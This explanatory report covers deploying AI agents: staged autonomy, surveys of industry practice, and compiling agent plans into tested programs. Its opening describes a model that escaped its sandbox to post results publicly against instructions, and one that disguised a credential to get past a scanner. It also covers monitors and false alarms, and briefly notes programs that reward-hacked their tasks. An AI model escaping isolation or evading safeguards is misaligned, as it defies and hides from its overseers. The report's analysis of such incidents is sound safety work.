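In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them publicly on GitHub. It spent an hour looking for a way out of its isolated environment, found one and published its method. Earlier models had given up when they met the same barrier. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method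 and used it in their own entries, so OpenAI couldn't undo the disclosure.

In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained an access credential, so the model disguised the credential to avoid detection. OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. The scanner checked one piece of text at a time. The full record contained much clearer evidence because the model had written, in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was trying to get around the scanner, though another model might not disclose this.

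OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions. If the monitor detects a possible attempt to get around a user's instruction or a safety limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue after checking. OpenAI then recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour and that everything they missed was of low severity. It has restored limited access.

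The account gives no detection rate, and OpenAI was evaluating its own safeguards. The model also didn't always repeat the original misbehaviour in the replays. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. It did no harm because it timed out, so the reassuring result was at least partly luck.

Monitoring sequences also interrupts harmless work. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its monitor cautious and has been adjusting it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. False alarms are hard to avoid when serious misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 10 sessions in 10,000 go wrong, and a monitor catches nine of them but also stops 2% of the harmless ones. It will raise about 209 alarms, of which about 200 are false. Users who have dismissed twenty false alarms in a row may not look closely at the next one.

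Monitoring a sequence therefore can't replace limits on single actions. A monitor that needs several steps to detect a problem would not stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

### Extending autonomy in stages

A company can expand what an agent may do in stages. The shop could start by having its agent recommend which pallets to crush, then let it act with approval, and later stop requiring approval for cheap stock. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* endorses this approach, saying that agents should gain autonomy as they demonstrate reliability.

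By the calculation above, the shop would need about 1,120 correct decisions in a row, or almost six months' worth, to be 95% confident that the agent makes fewer than one mistake in 375 decisions. Someone would have to open the pallets to check those decisions, because the reviewer misses a quarter of the mistakes. If the provider updates the model after five months, much of that evidence loses its value.

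Evidence from short tasks may not apply to long ones. OpenAI's existing tests missed behaviour that appeared when its model worked for hours. So a clean record on ten-step tasks is a weak reason to let an agent run overnight, even with the same tools.

A company also has to be willing to take autonomy away, as OpenAI did when it paused its model. This is easier while few people depend on the agent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out controls in a similar order: isolated environments during research, close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment once outside users have access.

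### What organisations do

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on current practice, drawn from a survey of people building agents and interviews with 20 teams. It reports that 68% of agents take at most ten steps ("fewer than 10" elsewhere in the paper) before a person intervenes, and that 47% take fewer than five.

These percentages cover only some of the survey's 306 responses. Only 86 responses concerned systems in service or in a pilot phase, and 60 of those included an answer to the question about steps, so 68% means about 41 systems. Even a random sample of 60 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and this one wasn't random. The team found respondents through an agent conference, a meetup, an online course and professional networks between July and October 2025. Pan and colleagues warn against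 treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

In 16 of the 20 cases described in the interviews, companies limited their agents by setting the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that helps clinics obtain insurance approval, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, though it decides how to do each part. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and only in an isolated environment with strict automated checks. Some agents could only read data and write reports for engineers. Others had the same permissions as the employee using them, or could reach the live system only through a simplified interface that hid its details. Several teams gave an agent to their own staff before letting customers use it.

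A limit of ten steps is a poor guide to risk without these other restrictions, since an agent with the wrong token can delete a database in one step. Read-only access also carries risk, because an agent can still retrieve confidential data, as 69% of the deployed agents in the survey did. The interviewed teams said they put quality and correctness ahead of security.

The research received gifts from 13 companies, including Amazon, Google, IBM and SAP, and some members of the team work at IBM or the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Many of these companies sell or use AI products, which is a reason for caution about the finding that 83% of practitioners who had evaluated alternatives preferred agents. These ties are less of a concern for the finding that companies tightly limit their agents' autonomy, because that finding does little to promote AI products.

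In 2025, Vu and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners, none of whom had used such agents, so their answers reflect expectations rather than experience. Only ten knew the term "agentic AI". Vu and colleagues recommend, among other things, having a fallback for when an agent fails. Two of the five researchers work at SAP, which sells software for managing business processes.

Studies from 2026 also find cautious use of agents, though they mostly cover software development. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) rated 12 companies from 0 to 5 by the most advanced practice each had in live use. Seven companies were at level 1, four at level 2 and one at level 3. At level 2, agents had bounded tasks such as reviewing code or analysing logs, and people or tests checked the output before anyone relied on it. Participants also feared losing track of their own code because agents wrote it faster than people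 could review it.

It is harder to tell from questionnaires how much freedom agents have. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a study of eleven teams at one software organisation, 32 of 33 respondents said that their agent could edit files, run commands or open changes for review. The question didn't cover whether they used these abilities or how closely they supervised the agent. An organisation would learn more from its permission settings and logs than from asking staff.

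*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which covers 30 products, gives a less cautious picture. On six business platforms, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and n8n, people configure an agent in advance, and an event such as a new email can then start it and have it run without human involvement. This is consistent with the survey, because a product may allow far more autonomy than most customers use.

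The index found a documented way to pause or stop the agent for 20 of the 30 products. The other ten may have an undocumented one. A deployer should find out before an emergency whether a product has such a control, and should test exactly what it stops. In Claude Code, for example, an administrator can turn off dynamic workflows for a whole organisation, but according to Anthropic's documentation, a run already in progress keeps going, so someone has to stop it separately.

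## Turning a generated plan into fixed software

A shop that recalls a product every few months gains little from having a model write a new script each time, and any of those scripts could leave out the eligibility condition, as Tuesday's did. Instead, the shop could have a model write the script once, then test it thoroughly and run it like ordinary software. The shop still wouldn't have to write the process by hand, and people could read the steps before the next request arrived.

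The fixed version can be a saved script that worked, a process that software extracts from records of earlier runs, or a program that a model writes from a specification. In each case, a fault that gets past the tests will recur in every run.

### Saving a script that worked

Claude Code lets a user save the script of a finished run as a command, according to Anthropic's documentation. If the user saves the command in the project's folder, everyone who copies the project gets it.

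The recall script needs a change before it can handle a toaster, because its first prompt names the kettle. A saved script can take inputs through a variable called `args`:

```diff
- agent('Find every open refund ticket for the recalled kettle.',
+ agent(`Find every open refund ticket for the recalled ${args}.`,
```

If an employee runs the new version without naming a product, `args` has no value and JavaScript puts the word "undefined" in the prompt. The subagent then has to guess which product to look for. One more line of code could stop the run when the input is missing.

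Even with a saved script, what the subagents do within each stage can still vary between runs. They use the model of the session that started the run unless someone has assigned them one, so two employees can run the same command on the same day with different models.

*Agents Want to Compile* (Crosley, 2026) recommends using an agent the first time a task comes up and a fixed version from the second time on. The essay gives no measurements, and one good run is weak evidence that a script is correct. Tuesday's script paid all 200 customers, but only 130 qualified, so it would handle a random ticket correctly 65% of the time. It would handle ten random tickets all correctly only about 1.3% of the time (0.65¹⁰).

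### Writing a program from a specification

In Trooskens and colleagues' system, a person specifies the inputs and rules in a structured text file. The system picks templates for routine jobs such as database access and retries, and a model writes only the business logic, in functions of 20 to 50 lines. The program then has to pass four stages of validation. If it fails one, the model gets the error message and tries again.

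| Stage | What happens | A fault it could catch in a refund program |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Security | Scanners search the code for known weaknesses | A complaint's text goes straight into a database command |
| Syntax | Tools parse the code and check its types and style | A misspelled field name |
| Execution | The program runs on prepared cases in an isolated environment | A crash when the purchase history is empty |
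| Accuracy | Software compares the outputs with known correct answers | A refund for a claim that doesn't qualify |

Trooskens and colleagues tested this on 400 function-calling tasks, in which a system reads a request in ordinary language, picks the right function and fills in its inputs. The system completed 384 (96%). All 400 programs passed the syntax and execution stages at the first attempt, and the accuracy stage caught the 16 that gave wrong answers. Without that stage, those programs would have run with no error message. Security scanning was less thorough, finding 15 of 20 deliberately vulnerable programs in a separate test, with no false alarms on 20 harmless ones.

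The accuracy stage can only catch faults that its test cases reveal. One of the paper's examples decides whether an insurer will cover a diabetes and weight-loss drug. A model extracts facts from the doctor's notes, and fixed code approves patients who have type 2 diabetes, or who have a body mass index (BMI) of at least 30 and have tried other treatments without success. The specification calls for a check that the BMI is between 10 and 100, but the printed program checks a blood sugar reading instead. Unless the extraction step contains the missing check, a BMI of 29.0 misread as 290 could lead to an approval. A test set without an impossible BMI would not reveal that the check is missing.

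### When the program pays for itself

Writing and validating a program costs more than answering one request, so the program has to save enough on later requests. If it takes *G* tokens to generate, a model uses *r* tokens to handle a request directly, and the finished program uses *c* tokens per request, the costs are equal after

*n*\* = *G* / (*r* − *c*)

requests. Trooskens and colleagues report 9,600 tokens for generation, 552 for a direct answer and none for running the program. That gives 9,600 / 552, or about 17.4, so the program is ahead from the 18th request. After 1,000 requests, direct answers would have used 552,000 tokens, about 57 times as many.

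The result is sensitive to *c*. If the program still needed a 300-token model call for each request, it would take 39 requests to save tokens overall. If that call used 552 tokens, the program would never save any.

The formula also leaves out people's time. At the prices in the paper, a direct answer costs about two cents. If an employee who costs $40 an hour spends one hour reviewing the program, the shop needs nearly 1,900 requests to recover the money. Writing the specification and the correct answers for the accuracy stage takes time too.

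More fundamentally, the break-even point assumes the program written for one request can handle the next 17, and the experiment doesn't seem to have tested this. Trooskens and colleagues count 400 compilations for 400 tasks, so each program apparently handled only the request it was written for. If each compilation took 9,600 tokens, the whole set took 3.84 million, compared with about 221,000 for direct answers. They also measured consistency on 1,000 identical inputs, but a shop needs correct answers to a thousand different tickets, which is much harder.

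Five of the nine researchers work at XY.AI Labs, a company in this business, so they have an interest in a low break-even point. They have released their test suite, so others can check the results.

### Invoices

The second test is closer to repeated work. It uses 5,680 invoices from hundreds of suppliers, with different layouts and many badly scanned pages. Software has to extract the individual items and key fields such as the date and the total.

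| Method | Key fields correct | Items correct | Time per invoice |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Fixed text patterns, no model | 20.3% | 59.7% | 0.6 milliseconds |
| Fixed program that calls a model to extract fields | 80.0% | 80.4% | 2.7 seconds |
| Direct model call | 80.0% | 74.5% | 6.3 seconds |

Text patterns alone got about one customer name in ten right. A pattern can find a number after the words "Invoice no.", but it has trouble telling the customer from the supplier when each invoice puts them in a different place. The better program used a model to identify the customer and fixed everything around that step in advance, including the prompt, the form of the answer and the conditions for calling the model.

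The 2.7 seconds is a median. About 10% of the invoices needed retries, which raised the average to 10.3 seconds, and the slowest took about three minutes. Trooskens and colleagues don't report how many tokens it took to process the invoices, so readers can't calculate a break-even point for the more realistic of the two tests.

### Learning a process from earlier runs

A company that already uses an agent can build a fixed process from the agent's records. In a method from Kumar and colleagues, a model gives each step of an agent's recorded reasoning a short label, such as "verify suspect alibi". It merges labels that mean the same thing and turns the most frequent ones into functions that later programs can call. For a set of medical calculations, this took about ten minutes and cost $0.30.

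Another model then writes a program that uses the functions. After each trial on practice questions, it reads the failures and proposes a new version, which replaces the old one if it gets more practice questions right. On eight tasks, the best combination of learned functions and learned programs averaged 0.76, compared with 0.55 for the workflows that Kumar and colleagues built by hand. It cost $0.73 per 100 tasks, while an agent using the same learned functions cost $11.17.

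The gain in accuracy is less certain than it looks. The 0.76 combines the best rounds for each task, scored on the same questions used to pick those rounds, while the 0.55 comes from separate test questions. The paper's baseline scores also vary between tables. The hand-built trip-planning workflow scores 0.21 on the test questions but 0.50 at the start of a learning run. The stepwise agent averages 0.44 on the eight tasks in one table, but its scores in another average 0.47.

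About four fifths of the improvement came from two tasks, planning trips and scheduling meetings. On both, the learned program scored 100% without calling a model. Excluding these tasks, the learned programs averaged 0.68 and the hand-built ones 0.63.

Kumar and colleagues found that, for three tasks, their methods produced programs that did not use the functions they were supposed to. Instead, the programs extracted facts from the question with text patterns and then searched for a solution by ordinary computation. Some were hundreds of steps long. Kumar and colleagues call this "reward hacking", although most of these programs also worked on new questions.

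For trip planning, a search program may well be better than a chain of model calls. The program that scored 100% on the rules for basketball trades, where the hand-built workflow scored 61%, is harder to interpret. It may apply the rules correctly, or it may exploit patterns in how people wrote the test questions. Someone has to read the program to find out, because the score alone doesn't show which.

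A fixed program always has steps that people can read in principle, but it may be so complex that nobody in the company understands it. Programmers measure the complexity of code by counting the independent paths through it. The programs in Trooskens and colleagues' experiment averaged 23.8 on this measure, compared with about 8 for code that people write.

Software that learns only from successful runs might also copy one in which the refund agent paid before checking the policy. That run would count as a success because the customer happened to qualify. Before extracting anything from successful runs, a company should therefore discard those in which an agent broke a rule.

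### Reusable instructions for websites

Failed runs can be useful as well. The system in *ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026) learns from successes and failures on websites. It takes a task, such as searching for a flight, and creates three variations, which change the details, the category (one-way instead of return, for example) and the website. An agent attempts the original task and each variation five times, for a total of 20 runs.

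A model uses the failures to write checks, such as "after entering the number of adults, make sure the field shows that number". It draws on the successes for the main steps and for ways to recover when a check fails. The result is written instructions rather than a program, so the agent still chooses each click. After a step with a check, the system shows a model a screenshot of the page and asks whether the condition holds. If it doesn't, the agent tries the recovery steps up to three times before asking the user for help.

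Liu and colleagues compared different kinds of guidance on 15 tasks and their variations:

| What the agent received | Success rate |
| :- | :- |
| The request alone | 24.2% |
| The record of a successful run | 41.4% |
| A plan drawn from successful runs | 48.6% |
| Instructions with checks but no recovery steps | 50.1% |
| Instructions with checks and recovery steps | 70.1% |

The recovery steps made a large difference. Without them, agents often repeated the same mistake when they retried.

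The paper describes the variations as unseen, but the system had built its instructions from runs on those same variations. The figures therefore show how well the instructions work for familiar tasks on familiar websites. A model judged whether each run succeeded, and it agreed with a person in only 35 of 45 cases. Liu and colleagues also left out three variations that had failed every time because the websites required visitors to prove they were human.

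If those success rates hold, the agent needs about 4.1 attempts per success without the instructions and 1.4 with them. After eight successes, the attempts saved would outnumber the 20 initial runs. The actual number of successes needed is higher, because each check adds a model call and someone has to notice which attempts failed.

### When to fix a plan, and what to test

A process is a good candidate for fixed software when the same kind of request keeps coming in and new plans for it keep having the same stages. If the plans differ because the requests do, a company that saves one will apply a plan made for one case to all the others. Crosley makes the related point that a plan fixed before anyone understands the problem preserves the misunderstanding.

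The program also has to last long enough. If a supplier's website changes every three months and the shop visits it twice a week, a program runs about 26 times between changes. At the rates above, that would be enough to offset 9,600 tokens but far too few to offset an hour of review.

Next, the shop should test the program on requests that played no part in creating or choosing it. This matters most when a model has produced many candidates. Suppose ten programs each handle half of all requests correctly. On a test of 20 requests, the best of the ten will score about 67% on average, purely by luck. Consistent with this, Kumar and colleagues saw scores drop on new questions after they searched through many set-ups. The set-up that did best on medical calculations scored 78% on the questions used to choose it and 41.7% on new ones.

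For the recall, the test should include claims that don't qualify, empty purchase histories and a ticket that appears twice.

### Noticing that the surroundings have changed

If a supplier moves the download button on its website, a program that looks for the button in the old place fails on every run, so the problem is easy to notice. A changed rule is more dangerous. If the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, a program with the 30-day limit written into it will keep approving refunds after day 14 without reporting an error.

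Rerunning the original tests won't reveal this, because their expected answers date from when the program was written. The shop needs to record the policy, data formats and model version it built the program for. If any of these changes, the shop should suspend the program until someone has checked it.

It can also watch the results. Suppose the program normally approves 65% of claims. In a batch of 200, the share will usually fall between about 58% and 72% by chance. If the share suddenly rises to 85%, someone should look at the claims. The cause may be harmless, such as a faulty batch of kettles. A gradual change is harder to see. Trooskens and colleagues note that checking the form of a model's answers can't detect drift in their meaning, and they didn't measure such drift over long periods of use.

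Crosley argues that when the surroundings change, a company should have a model regenerate the plan and then review the differences, instead of editing the plan by hand. This makes sense when a website is redesigned, but when only the return period changes, it is safer to edit that one number, because a regenerated program could also differ in ways unrelated to the policy. Either way, the company should update the expected answers in its tests and run the full set on the new version.

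### Going back to a model

A fixed program needs a fallback for requests it can't handle. Kumar and colleagues also have a model turn single steps of a workflow into code that can decline to answer. When it declines, the workflow passes the step to a language model as before. Wrong answers don't trigger this fallback, so they keep the code only if it rarely answers wrongly on questions set aside for testing. At least one step passed this test on seven of 13 sets of tasks.

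In the refund process, a purchase date of 03/04/2026 could mean 3 April or 4 March. Code that assumes the day comes first may refuse a valid claim, and nobody will notice unless the customer complains. The code can instead pass the claim to a model, which takes one model call.

Falling back doesn't ruin the savings unless it happens often. If a share *f* of requests goes back to the model at the full cost *r*, the break-even point becomes

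*n*\* = *G* / ((1 − *f*)*r* − *c*)

With the earlier figures, if one request in five goes to the model, the program gets ahead at the 22nd request instead of the 18th. If nine in ten do, it gets ahead at the 174th. Yuan and colleagues give some reason to expect that only a modest share of requests will need the model when the work is uniform. They found that a cheaper fixed workflow could also answer a substantial fraction of the reading questions that a newly generated workflow solved.

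The fallback can hide a broken program. If the supplier's website changes and every request goes to an agent, customers still get answers, and the shop may notice only when the bill arrives. The shop should track the share of requests that fall back to the agent and have the system send an alert when that share rises.

Handing a run over to an agent partway through is riskier, because an agent that receives only the original request may repeat a payment the program has already made. The agent also needs the list of finished steps.

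If the agent keeps receiving the same kind of request, the shop can use the records of those runs to extend the program. The old test cases should stay in the set, since a change that lets the program handle toasters could break it for kettles.
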